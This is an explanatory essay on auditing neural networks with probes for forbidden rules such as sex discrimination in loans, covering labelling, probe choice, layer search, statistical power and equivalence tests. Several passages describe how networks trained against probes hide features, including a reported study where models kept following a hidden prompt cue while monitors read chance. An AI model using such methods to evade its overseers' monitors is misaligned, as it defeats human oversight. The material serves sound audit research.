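Some rules prohibit a network from producing certain outputs. When a network obeys such a rule, the only sign in its output records is that those outputs are missing, and they could be missing for other reasons. For example, suppose a bank uses a network to approve loans, and its records show no approved loans above $500,000 for women. The network may be blocking them, or no woman may have applied for one.

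Agarwal's experiment with five banned recipe ingredients shows how this can undermine a probe. One version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B learned by imitating recipes in which a script had replaced all five ingredients, and another earned a reward for each ingredient it left out. Neither received an instruction to avoid anything, yet both learned the ban about equally well.

To train and test the probes, Agarwal labelled each ingredient by whether the finished recipe contained it. The probes were trained on 900 dishes and tested on 100 new ones. The best probe was right 83.8% of the time. Always answering "left out" is right 65% of the time, so the probe seems to have an advantage of 18.8 points.

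That baseline is misleading because it ignores differences between ingredients. The recipes left out butter 73% of the time, soy sauce 72%, sugar 67% and heavy cream even more often, but they usually contained garlic. Changing only the garlic answer to "used" raises the score from 65% to 77.4% without using any activations, which cuts the probe's advantage to 6.4 points. Two of Agarwal's probes, both at layer 8, matched these base rates exactly and so had learned nothing about individual dishes.

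Even the 6.4 points may reflect the dishes rather than the ban. Almost all of the probe's advantage came from soy sauce and sugar, the ingredients whose use depends most on the dish. A Scandinavian salmon recipe, for example, contains no soy sauce regardless of how the model was trained.

Suppose 30 of 100 dishes call for soy sauce, and a trained model leaves it out of 10 of those and the 70 others. Always guessing "left out" would then be right 80% of the time. A probe that detects only whether a dish calls for soy sauce would predict "left out" for the 70 and "used" for the 30. It would be right 90% of the time, 10 percentage points above the base rate, despite having no information about the ban.

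Agarwal proposes testing the probe only on dishes that would normally contain the ingredient. In the made-up example, the probe would predict "used" for all 30 of these dishes and be right for 20, so it would lose its advantage over always guessing "used".

Agarwal did not run this check, partly because it would leave too few dishes and partly because there is no objective list of what belongs in a dish. Programming might be a better setting. If a model learned to avoid an outdated library function, the auditor could tell from the task whether the function applies and from the code whether the model used it.

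The oddly low figure for garlic raises another doubt, because the paper doesn't specify which version of the model wrote the recipes used to make the labels. If that version had never learned the ban, the probe could not test for it.

Asking the model worked better than probing it. When Agarwal asked which ingredients it would personally use, its answers predicted its recipes 87.8% of the time. As with the probe, though, general knowledge of cooking would be enough to get many of these answers right. Asking the model to list what it avoids was much less useful. Before training, it named an average of 0.48 of the five ingredients, and the two trained versions named 0.16 and 0.07.

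Training also seems to have taught a broader rule than the intended one. When asked what a professional chef would put in a dish, the original model included at least one of the five ingredients 93% of the time, compared with 36% for the imitating version and 14% for the rewarded version. Agarwal infers that the models learned to suppress certain words in any context, rather than to avoid the ingredients only when answering for themselves. An auditor who labelled requests by whether the model was answering for itself would be testing for a distinction that is largely absent from the learned rule.

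### Detectors that ignore the rule

An auditor might try to avoid these problems by labelling violations directly. Companies already do something similar with compliance detectors, which take a written rule and a description of a case and classify whether the case breaks the rule. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta et al., 2026) tests whether the rule affects the classification.

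One detector, a linear probe on a language model's activations, was tested in 20 areas of regulation and company policy. Its average AUC was 0.952 with the correct rule and 0.955 with either no rule or a rule from an unrelated area. With the rule but no case, the average fell to 0.563. The probe was apparently detecting whether a case sounded like a violation. Several commercial and open detectors did no better, although some of them never receive the rule.

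Building a test that a detector can pass only by combining the rule with the case is harder than it looks. If the auditor keeps one case and alternates between a strict rule and a lenient one, a detector can pass by learning to recognise strict rules. Sadhu and colleagues instead paired each of two rules with each of two cases. In one example, a bank carries out simplified checks on a dormant account holding $2,500, and the rule sets the maximum balance for such checks.

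| | Retail account with $2,500 | Institutional account with $2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of $1,000 for retail and $5,000 for institutional accounts | Violation | Allowed |
| Limit of $5,000 for retail and $1,000 for institutional accounts | Allowed | Violation |

In each set of four examples, every rule appears once with a violation and once without, and so does every case, so neither predicts the answer by itself. Colour and turn are arranged the same way in Othello. A word-counting classifier scored exactly 0.5 on 200 such sets. The original probe stayed close to chance on all three language models tested. Even a nonlinear probe trained on these sets reached only 0.670 in the best case, and got all four answers right in 11% of sets, compared with 6.25% by guessing.

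One detector, LPG, reads the rule through a channel designed for it. It cited the position of the correct clause 91% to 95% of the time, but replacing that clause with one that allowed the conduct changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases. Evidently, LPG could cite the correct clause without basing its verdict on it.

An ordinary language model scored 0.507 when it had to answer immediately and 0.849 when it could write out its reasoning first. With reasoning, it got all four answers right in 74% of sets. Sadhu and colleagues ran the reasoning version on only 40 sets and gave it far more computation, so the experiment shows that the task is solvable, but not that reasoning is the only way to solve it. A network being audited may also work out whether a case breaks a rule only while writing its answer, in which case a probe on the activations beforehand would find nothing.

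The loan auditor would have the same problem if they asked lawyers to mark past refusals as discriminatory or fair. If most of the discriminatory ones involved part-time workers, a probe could learn to detect part-time work and would also flag men who worked part-time. The auditor can check for this by removing every indication of sex from the applications and running the probe again. If the probe does just as well, it wasn't relying on sex.

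### What to label in the loan audit

The simplest choice is still to label each applicant's sex. The auditor has reliable records, and a negative result would be some evidence against the most direct form of discrimination. However, a positive result is almost guaranteed because applications contain first names. Garg found that published probes for users' age, gender, education and economic status scored 0.94 to 0.98, but that a classifier counting words and phrases in the same conversations scored 0.92 to 0.98. The bank would likewise learn little from a high score for sex, except that people's names reveal their sex.

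Labelling proxies covers indirect forms of discrimination that the sex label can miss. But income, job history and perhaps career breaks can be legitimately relevant to the network's task, so probes will find them in fair networks too. Probes for proxies are probably most useful for deciding what to investigate next. If a probe can't find sex but easily finds career breaks, the auditor should compare how the network treats otherwise similar applicants with and without career breaks.

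The label closest to the forbidden rule is whether the decision changes when the auditor changes only the applicant's sex. The auditor gets this label by running each application twice, with the name and pronouns altered the second time. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) used paired applications like these to test seven language models on hiring, loans and university admissions. All the gender effects it reports for hiring favoured women, by about 3 to 5 percentage points. The auditor should therefore record the direction of each change, since an audit that looked only for rejected women would have missed these effects.

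The auditor can't rely on asking the network whether sex mattered. *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?* (2026) found that swapping the genders in a case often changed models' decisions, even though the models stated that gender had no influence. In one of the loan tests by Arcuschin and colleagues, mentioning a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points, but the model cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

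Changed decisions are an awkward label for a probe, though. They may be rare (Tripathy and Buckmann found only 22 in 1,500 pairs), and they cluster among borderline applications. If being a woman lowered every applicant's score by the same small amount, only those just above the cutoff would lose their loans, and a probe trained on changed decisions would mostly learn to recognise borderline cases. Since the bank's network outputs a number, the auditor can avoid this by labelling each application with how much that number rises or falls.

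Even this label covers only the changes the auditor makes. Replacing "Emily" with "Greg" leaves a career break in place, so a network that penalises career breaks would pass. The auditor would need a second set of pairs that differ in this proxy, and would have to decide how much of any difference the bank can justify by credit risk. In doing so, the auditor would also have tested the network's decisions directly, without a probe.

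## Choosing the probe, the layer and the token position

An auditor who has labelled the right feature can still miss it by using the wrong kind of probe or by probing the wrong layer or token position.

### Two bits that no linear probe can combine

Suppose one layer of the loan network holds only two numbers. The number a is 1 if the applicant is a woman and 0 if not, and b is 1 if the applicant has a job that mostly women do and 0 if not. All four combinations of a and b are equally common. The auditor trains a probe to detect applicants whose job is unusual for their sex, which means that exactly one of the numbers is 1.

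The same obstacle kept linear probes from decoding disc colours in Othello. The table shows each applicant's linear score, w₁a + w₂b, without the constant because it doesn't affect the ranking.

| Applicant | a | b | Unusual job for their sex? | Linear score | a + b − 2·max(0, a + b − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male builder | 0 | 0 | No | 0 | 0 |
| Female builder | 1 | 0 | Yes | w₁ | 1 |
| Male nurse | 0 | 1 | Yes | w₂ | 1 |
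| Female nurse | 1 | 1 | No | w₁ + w₂ | 0 |

The AUC compares each applicant who has an unusual job with each one who doesn't. The female builder outscores the male builder only if w₁ is positive, and the male nurse outscores the female nurse only if w₁ is negative, so exactly one of these comparisons is correct. The other two depend on w₂ in the same way. If a weight is zero, its two comparisons are ties, which count as half each. Every linear probe therefore has an AUC of exactly 0.5, and more applications would not help. A small nonlinear probe can compute the formula in the last column, which has an AUC of 1.

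Accuracy would be more confusing. A linear score with a suitable cutoff can classify three of the four applicants correctly by labelling everyone except the male builder as unusual. Logistic regression would not find this cutoff, because its loss is lowest here when it ignores both numbers and gives everyone a probability of 0.5.

A probe at this layer could recover sex or job type, but not the combination of the two, which the next layer could compute in one step.

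### A feature stored as a distance from a centre

Trained networks can store features in ways that linear probes can't read. One interpretability puzzle uses a small classifier that detects eight properties of a short text, such as whether it mentions food, a colour or a country, with more than 95% accuracy on each. At the classifier's 64-activation second hidden layer, linear probes have an AUC of at least 0.995 for seven of the properties but only 0.49 for countries. A nonlinear probe for countries reaches 0.99.

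The layer stores this property as distance from a centre along one direction in the activations. Texts that mention a country lie near the centre, and other texts lie further out on both sides. For example, country texts might score −1 or 1, and the others −5 or 5. Neither a high score nor a low one shows that a text mentions a country, but squaring the scores gives 1 for country texts and 25 for the rest.

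In the puzzle network, this direction is nearly the same as the one for food. The sign of the score shows whether a text mentions food, and its absolute value shows whether it mentions a country. The squared food score predicts mentions of countries with an AUC of 0.976. Mentions of food and of countries were almost unrelated in the texts, so the network was not exploiting a correlation between them.

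The network is tiny, and whoever set the puzzle presumably wanted a feature that linear probes would miss, so it is poor evidence of how common such codes are. Training a network against a linear probe can also produce them. In a follow-up experiment, training penalised a similar network whenever a linear classifier could detect countries. The linear AUC ended at 0.52 and the nonlinear AUC at 0.97. A bank that trained its network to defeat a linear probe might get the same result without intending to hide anything from other probes.

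### Information relative to a family of probes

The meaning of "absent" evidently depends on the probe. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that makes this explicit. They start with a family V of predictors, such as all linear probes, and define the usable information in activations X about a label Y as

usable information = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

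Each H is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in V can achieve. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the predictor gave to the correct label, and it is in bits if the logarithm is base 2. The predictor receives the activations as input for H(Y | X) but not for H(Y).

In the two-bit example, half of the applicants have an unusual job for their sex. Without the activations, the best guess is a probability of 0.5 for everyone, which gives a log loss of 1 bit. The best linear predictor makes the same guess with the activations, so they contain 0 bits of usable information for linear probes. A small nonlinear predictor can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the activations contain 1 bit of usable information for that family of predictors.

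If V, the set of allowed probes, includes every possible function, usable information becomes Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. This is roughly what people mean when they say a network "carries" a feature. Auditors can almost never measure mutual information, so a report that a feature is absent should specify which probes that finding applies to.

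Usable information is an average, so like the AUC it can be low even when the signal is strong in a few applications. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of the measure for single examples. If using the activations raises the probability a probe gives the correct label for one woman from 0.5 to 0.98, they provide log₂(0.98/0.5) = 0.97 bits about her label. The figure is negative when the activations lower that probability.

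Computation can create usable information but not mutual information, and this difference matters for audits. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages about an opponent's plans. Encryption does not reduce the mutual information between the messages and the plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt the messages. But an ordinary reader can use them only after decryption, so decrypting them creates usable information.

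The data processing inequality therefore fails for usable information, so it can't support the step from "carries no such feature" to "lacks the rule". If the next layer of the loan network computed the last column of the table, a linear probe there would have an AUC of 1, even though a linear probe one layer earlier had an AUC of 0.5. So a linear probe that finds nothing at layer 10 doesn't limit what layer 11 can use. To rule out use by probing a single layer, the auditor would need a family of probes that includes anything the remaining layers could compute, and training a probe that large is impractical for most audits.

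### Features that a network uses equally but stores unequally

A network can store one feature much more strongly than another that matters just as much to its output. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to compute two unrelated features of a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input. The hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, a four-bit version of the two-bit problem. The remaining inputs were noise. Each feature had its own output, and the trained networks computed both perfectly on new inputs.

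In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) found that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variation in the activations at the last layer before the outputs, while the hard one explained about 5%.

The gap arose partly because the networks learned the easy feature first. Training them on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. A network can also compute a complicated feature in several ways, which spreads the signal over more directions. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained the networks on the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of the four relevant inputs.

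Rarity had a similar effect to difficulty. Features present in 10% of the examples explained less of the variation than equally difficult ones present in 50%. In transformers, the type of network behind most language models, features that had to appear earlier in the output tended to be stronger. The effect of difficulty had exceptions. Some image networks favoured shape over colour although colour was easier to learn, and one combination of training settings slightly favoured hard features.

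An auditor who starts with the strongest patterns in the activations could easily overlook a forbidden rule, because the rule might apply to few applicants, depend on a combination of properties, and be learned only after the network has learned to use income and debt. Principal component analysis, for example, reduces the activations to the few combinations that vary most. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two components, the easy feature could still be decoded perfectly, but the hard one could be decoded only at chance until they kept at least four. Adding more easy features to the task moved the hard one to lower-ranked components. They expect similar problems with sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many candidate features, because training rewards them for reproducing the largest variations.

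A probe trained on the right label is less vulnerable. The network's outputs are weighted sums of the last layer's activations, so a linear probe at that layer can in principle detect both the hard feature and the easy one. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) reports a direct test of whether weakening a signal hides it from a probe. The researchers shrank some directions in language models' activations without deleting them, then trained new linear probes. The average AUC was 0.928 before and after the shrinking.

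A probe can still miss a weakly stored feature if the auditor compresses the activations first or penalises large weights, a common way to stop a probe memorising its training data. If a feature explains a tenth as much variation along a single direction, the probe needs a weight about three times as large to separate the scores equally well. The usual penalty grows with the square of the weight, so the penalty would be ten times as large.

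A probe may also learn the wrong feature. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the same activations to predict a label that an easy feature and a harder one predicted equally well. When both were strong predictors, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. A probe for sex is therefore more likely to detect nurses instead if the network stores occupation more strongly than sex.

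A weakly stored feature can still have a large effect. By adding a suitable pattern to the activations, the researchers could flip the network's answer about either feature without changing its answer about the other, and the hard feature needed a smaller change to the activations.

Lampinen and colleagues warn of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers study the features that are easiest to detect. Testing whether those features affect the output doesn't solve the problem, because researchers choose what to test using the same biased tools. In the worst case, a system could use homomorphic encryption to calculate with encrypted data without ever decrypting it. A loan network built this way could use an applicant's sex at every layer without any simple probe detecting it. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for most practical purposes, so it is an unlikely explanation for a negative audit,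 but it shows that a network can compute with features without making them readable.

### Probes at chance with something left to find

The clearest real examples come from attempts to remove information. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) trained networks on tweets alongside a second classifier, the adversary, which was trained to predict an attribute of the tweet's author from the network's activations. The network was trained to do its main task while making the adversary fail. In one case, the main task was to classify tweets as positive or negative, and the adversary predicted the author's race, which had been inferred from location and wording.

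Elazar and Goldberg trained a network on tweets against an adversary that tried to predict race. When the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, where chance was 50%, they froze the network and trained a new classifier of the same design on the same tweets. It reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on a larger set of tweets not used in the adversarial training. In three other experiments, on race, gender and age, the adversaries were also near chance, while new classifiers reached 57.3% to 63.1%. Without an adversary, a classifier could predict race in the first experiment with 64.5% accuracy, so the adversarial training had removed only part of the information.

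The new classifier was no more powerful than the adversary. It presumably did better because it was trained on a fixed network, whereas the adversary was trained on a network that was itself being trained to defeat it. An auditor should therefore ignore the score of any probe that was used to train the network, and train a new one. Using five adversaries at once lowered the new classifier's accuracy on race to 54.8%, but no method that Elazar and Goldberg tried removed the information completely.

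Changing the type of classifier can also reveal more. Xu and colleagues trained systems on three datasets common in fairness research to hide sensitive attributes from one family of neural networks, and found that other families could usually extract more information about those attributes. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tests a newer removal method on the same collection of tweets that Elazar and Goldberg used for race. On one task, a neural network then predicted the hidden attribute with 52.9% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for always guessing the more common answer. A classifier that copies the labels of the most similar tweets reached 57.3%. An auditor who had tried only the neural network might well have concluded that its accuracy was due to chance.

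Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, studied gender in word vectors, the lists of numbers that many language systems use to represent words. An earlier method had calculated a "gender direction" from pairs such as "he" and "she" and removed it from words that should be neutral, such as "nurse". Measured along that direction, no bias remained. Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words that had been most biased, half towards each gender, and used an algorithm to sort them into two groups without labels. The groups matched the words' original bias 92.5% of the time. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the original bias of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy. For a second removal method, the groups matched 85.6% of the time and the classifier was 96.5% accurate.

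The gender information survived in the relations between words. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "teacher". One fixed direction failed to detect this information, though a newly trained linear probe might have found another direction that worked. An auditor who reuses a gender direction from an earlier study, or from an older version of the network, searches much more narrowly than one who trains a new probe.

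These experiments show that information remained, but not that anything used it. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) also tracked behaviour, using language models that behaved differently depending on a cue in the prompt. One agreed with a false claim if the prompt introduced a flat-earther. Further training penalised the models whenever a probe could detect the cue at the last layer. In one case, the probe's performance fell to about chance, but the model kept following the cue. The bank should worry about this kind of audit failure, in which the probe finds nothing although the model has the rule. In another case, the behaviour stopped although the probe could still detect the cue.

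Santos-Grueiro therefore distinguishes between failing to extract information and erasing it. The probe in these experiments was an adversary trained alongside the model, so a new probe might have detected the cue, as Elazar and Goldberg's warning suggests.

Erasure is also hard to define. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts knowledge as concealed if some prompt, password or trigger can restore it, and as erased if nothing can restore it without changing the model's weights. Knowledge erased in this sense can still sometimes return after light retraining, which would matter to a bank that updates its network every few months.

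### What a stronger probe costs

A more powerful probe can detect more hidden features, but it can also learn to compute a feature that the network doesn't compute. In the two-bit example, the nonlinear probe may be combining sex and job type when the network never does.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. The paper probed a language model for parts of speech. Its control task gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can get these labels right only by memorising each word's label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

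| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger nonlinear probe was only 0.1 points better than the linear one on the real task, but it was far better at memorising meaningless labels. Shrinking it to 10 hidden units barely reduced its accuracy and restored much of the selectivity. Penalising large weights also improved selectivity at suitable settings, as did training on fewer examples for this task. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, did not reliably help.

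The loan auditor could assign each first name a random colour and train a second probe to predict the colour. If this probe does about as well as the probe for sex, the sex probe's score may show only that the activations identify names. Testing the sex probe on names missing from its training data would then help show whether the network groups women's names together.

Low selectivity is a reason to doubt a probe's result, but it doesn't prove the result wrong. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that got 74.5% on randomly assigned parts of speech, although other tests suggested that the probe learned little by itself. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't contain information about random labels. Activations may well identify each word, which makes the labels easier to learn. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring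 how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. The count reflects how hard the labels are to learn as well as the probe's final accuracy, so memorising random labels takes many bits even if the probe eventually gets them right.

A more powerful probe isn't always more sensitive. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), a nonlinear probe did slightly better than a linear one on some models but worse on others, in one case scoring 0.525 against the linear probe's 0.560. A larger family of probes contains better ones in principle, but training may not find them.

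When a stronger probe does raise sensitivity, the main drawback is that positive results become weaker evidence. Suppose it raises an audit's sensitivity from 0.5 to 0.7 and its false-alarm rate from 5% to 20%. With a prior of 10%, a negative result now lowers the probability of the forbidden rule to 4.0% instead of 5.5%, but a positive result raises it to only 28% instead of 53%. The stronger probe may be the better choice if the auditor uses it to decide what to investigate further, but it is the worse choice if the bank will treat a positive result as proof.

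### Searching many layers and tokens

Where a probe is applied matters as much as which probe is used. Hewitt and Liang found that probes on the first layer of their language model were slightly more accurate than probes on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4). The first-layer probes may have been more accurate only because that layer made individual words easier to identify. Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers to answer questions about strings of nested brackets. Nesting depth explained the most variation midway through the network, but the type of the first bracket, a much simpler feature, explained the most just before the output.

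Many language models let each token draw only on the tokens before it, so only the last token's activations can reflect the whole application. A signal for sex there is more informative than one at the applicant's first name, because the network must have moved it from the name or some other clue. A probe on the last layer may miss this signal, though. If the network has already subtracted a few points from women's scores, the activations there may hold only the lower score, which many men have too. The best place to start is probably the last token, in layers somewhat before the output.

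An auditor who isn't sure where to look can probe every location and take the best score. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) does this to check whether further training has destroyed what a network had learned. It fits a probe at the input and after every layer and reports the highest accuracy, so that a signal surviving at any layer can show up. This is cautious when the auditor hopes to report an absence, but when the claim is that something is present, it creates false alarms unless the auditor raises the threshold.

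This example shows how much the correction reduces the chance of detecting a real signal. Suppose the auditor tests each probe on 500 women and 500 men. If there is no signal, a probe's AUC will exceed 0.530 by chance about 5% of the time. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, the auditor can divide 5% by the number of places searched and set the AUC threshold for each place to match that lower rate. The last column assumes that one place has a real signal, with a true AUC of 0.56.

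| Places searched | Threshold for each AUC | Chance of detecting the real signal at its own location |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.530 | 95% |
| 40 (every layer at one token) | 0.555 | 60% |
| 24,000 (every layer at 600 tokens) | 0.584 | 9% |

An auditor who searches everywhere is certain to look in the right place, but a weak signal there is unlikely to remain significant after correction for the number of probes. Without that correction, about 1,200 of the 24,000 probes would exceed 0.530 by chance.

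Dividing the 5% in this way is too strict when neighbouring layers hold similar activations, because those layers tend to score high by chance together. The auditor can instead shuffle the labels, repeat the entire search and record the best score, then do this several hundred times. The real best score counts as significant only if it beats 95% of the shuffled ones. *Refit the Probe* uses a simpler check, shuffling the labels to test individual layers. On a yes-or-no task, its control probes averaged between 0.498 and 0.502, while the real ones scored at least 0.9997.

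Shuffling the labels has to preserve any incidental pattern that a probe could exploit. If the women in the sample wrote longer applications, a probe trained on tokens from many positions could partly predict sex from a token's position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem by shuffling labels only among activations from the same position. Its probes trained on the real labels outperformed these controls by an average of 0.284 AUC on one model and 0.263 on another, so they were detecting more than position.

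The auditor can avoid most of the correction by splitting the applications into two sets. The first is used to choose the most promising place, and the second to test only that place, with a threshold of 0.530. With 40 candidates, this will usually pick out a signal of 0.56. With 24,000 independent candidates and 1,000 applications to choose from, the best score by luck alone would typically be about 0.57, so the auditor would often pick the wrong place and find nothing there.

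## Choosing the inputs and how many are needed

An auditor who labels the right feature and probes the right place can still find nothing if too few applications in the sample contain any sign of the applicant's sex, or if the sample is too small for a weak signal to stand out from chance. A test's power is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size, and a negative result from a test with low power is weak evidence that the effect is absent. Researchers who test language models seldom calculate power. According to *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026), they usually use however many examples the dataset contains.

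### How neutral texts dilute a signal

Suppose the bank starts removing first names before the network receives the applications. An applicant's sex now shows only if the employer's letter says "she" or "he", and most letters avoid both. Hai and Li model this kind of audit mathematically. In their model, a fraction α of the texts are marked, meaning they contain an explicit sign of the person's group, and the rest are neutral.

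In the model, the activations for marked texts form two bell-shaped clouds of the same shape, one for women and one for men. The separation s is the distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations. The activations for neutral texts form a third cloud halfway between the other two, whatever the applicant's sex. The best AUC that any linear probe can achieve is then

best AUC = α²·Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)·Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

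Φ(x) is the probability that a random draw from the standard bell curve is below x. The three terms correspond to three kinds of woman-man pair. In a fraction α² of pairs, both applications are marked, and the woman gets the higher score with probability Φ(s/√2). In a fraction 2α(1 − α), only one is marked, so the centres are half as far apart. In the remaining pairs, neither is marked, and the probe ranks half of them correctly by chance.

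With s = 2, the two values of Φ are 0.921 and 0.760. If 30% of the letters contain a pronoun, the best AUC is 0.09 × 0.921 + 0.42 × 0.760 + 0.245, or about 0.65. If only 10% do, it is 0.55. On letters that all contain a pronoun, the same network would give an AUC of 0.92.

### How many test applications are enough

Even if a network has no information about sex, a probe will rarely score exactly 0.5. On n test applications, half of them from women, the AUC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 1/√(3n), which is 0.029 for 400 applications. To keep the false-alarm rate at 5%, the auditor should count only an AUC above 0.548 as positive. Hai and Li derive the smallest marked fraction that a test of this kind can reliably detect:

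α* ≈ 2.05(z₁₋δ + z₁₋γ) / (s√n)

The false-alarm rate is δ, and γ is the probability of missing a real signal, so the power is 1 − γ. Each z is the point on the standard bell curve that has the fraction in its subscript below it, so a fraction 1 − δ of the curve lies below z₁₋δ. With a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the two z values are 1.645 and 0.842, which sum to 2.487. For s = 2 and n = 400, the threshold is 2.05 × 2.487 / (2 × 20), or about 0.13. The formula is an approximation for weak signals, and solving the full condition gives 0.14.

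An audit of 400 applications would therefore almost certainly detect the signal if 30% of the letters were marked, but would have only about a 55% chance of detecting it if 10% were. The next table shows roughly how many test applications the auditor would need for 80% power at s = 2.

| Marked fraction | Best AUC | Test applications needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.647 | 95 |
| 10% | 0.551 | 790 |
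| 3% | 0.516 | 8,500 |
| 1% | 0.505 | 76,000 |

Halving the marked fraction roughly quadruples the number of applications needed, so choosing better applications usually takes less effort than collecting more. A few dozen might be enough if the auditor used only letters with a pronoun, but the result would then apply only to such letters.

These figures are optimistic because they assume the best possible probe. In simulations where Hai and Li knew the true separation, the marked fraction had to be about 2 to 2.5 times the theoretical threshold before trained probes detected the signal half the time. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* also found the textbook sample-size formula unreliable at the sample sizes it recommends, so the auditor should check the plan by simulation.

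*CleanScore* (2026) simulated audits with advantages of known size to test its method for auditing whether models have an advantage on a benchmark. Audits with 100 items never detected an advantage of ten percentage points or less, and they detected a twenty-point advantage 4% of the time.

### Six models and four kinds of bias

Hai and Li tested their formula on six language models (four sizes of GPT-2, plus BERT-base and Qwen2.5-7B) and four types of bias (gender, race, religion and age). Marked sentences used words such as "man" and "woman", and neutral ones used "person" or "individual" in the same contexts. When every sentence was marked, the probes' AUC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and bias. When 30% of 300 sentences were marked, it fell to between 0.67 and 0.73. The formula gives a maximum of about 0.755 for that percentage, and Hai and Li attribute the shortfall to training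 the probes on limited data.

They also measured s once for each combination, using only marked sentences, and used it to predict the AUC at nine marked fractions. The average error was 0.015 for the median combination and 0.048 for the worst. This is good evidence that neutral texts dilute the signal as the formula predicts, but it barely tests the role of s, because the measured values of s were between 8 and 40 and the predicted AUC hardly depends on s above about 6.

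Separations in real text are probably smaller. When a language model paraphrased the sentences to make them more natural, s fell by about half, and for gender in Qwen2.5-7B it fell from 8.3 to 2.8. The AUC on marked sentences stayed close to 1, because any separation above 4 gives at least 0.997. A near-perfect score on matched pairs is therefore weak evidence of how well a probe will do on ordinary applications.

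An auditor with few applications may want to use cross-validation, which trains several probes so that each application can test a probe that was not trained on it. Hai and Li repeated this procedure five times on random noise, using different splits. Treating the five repeats as independent evidence produced false alarms 22% to 37% of the time instead of 5%. The simplest remedy is to keep one separate test set.

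The most doubtful assumption is that neutral texts contain no information about the group. The experiments guaranteed this by labelling neutral sentences at random, but labels in real applications are not random. Hai and Li applied gender probes trained only on marked sentences to neutral sentences about people's jobs. The probes distinguished male-dominated jobs from female-dominated ones with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87. When the labels of neutral sentences matched the stereotype 75% of the time, the AUC levelled off at 0.64 to 0.69 as the marked fraction fell, instead of dropping to 0.5.

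A nurse's application without a pronoun is thus only partly neutral, and counting pronouns will understate how much signal the applications contain.

The model also assumes that the clouds of points are bell-shaped and that the neutral cloud lies midway between the others. The midpoint assumption was roughly right for 22 of the 24 combinations. All the experiments were in English and compared two groups at a time.

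### Why a stronger probe does not help

A nonlinear probe can detect a signal that a linear probe can't, but a neutral text has no signal to detect. In Hai and Li's model, the higher an application scores on the best linear probe, the more likely it is to come from a woman. No other ranking of the applications can do better, so the formula's limit applies to every kind of probe. If the cloud of neutral texts is off-centre, the proof no longer holds exactly, and another kind of probe could do slightly better.

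More flexible probes usually did worse. Hai and Li compared three kinds of probe in 72 settings with 300 sentences each. The median AUC difference from the linear probe was −0.015 for a small neural network and −0.068 for a kernel method, another nonlinear classifier. The linear probe detected the signal in 69 settings, the neural network in 53 and the kernel method in 46. A flexible probe has more to learn from the same few examples, which evidently hurt performance more than the flexibility helped.

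### Showing that a signal is small

If 400 test applications give an AUC of 0.52, the result is not significantly above chance, but the true AUC could easily be 0.55. No standard test can show that an effect is exactly zero, as *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains. To show that the signal is too small to matter, the auditor needs an equivalence test.

*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the usual kind of equivalence test, called two one-sided tests because it checks separately whether the effect could be too large in either direction. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) shows that its version of the test, at the usual 5% level, is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies within a margin chosen beforehand.

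An auditor who collects too little data tends to get a reassuring answer from an ordinary test, because the null hypothesis is that there is no signal. With an equivalence test, a small sample makes that answer harder to get, because the data must rule out the null hypothesis that the signal is large enough to matter.

Suppose the auditor decides in advance that an AUC of 0.55 or more would matter. Only the upper limit is relevant, because a probe that detects sex should score above 0.5.

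| Test applications | Observed AUC | 90% interval | Significantly above chance? | Shown to be below 0.55? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.50 | 0.452 to 0.548 | No | Yes, barely |
| 400 | 0.52 | 0.472 to 0.568 | No | No |
| 4,000 | 0.52 | 0.505 to 0.535 | Yes | Yes |

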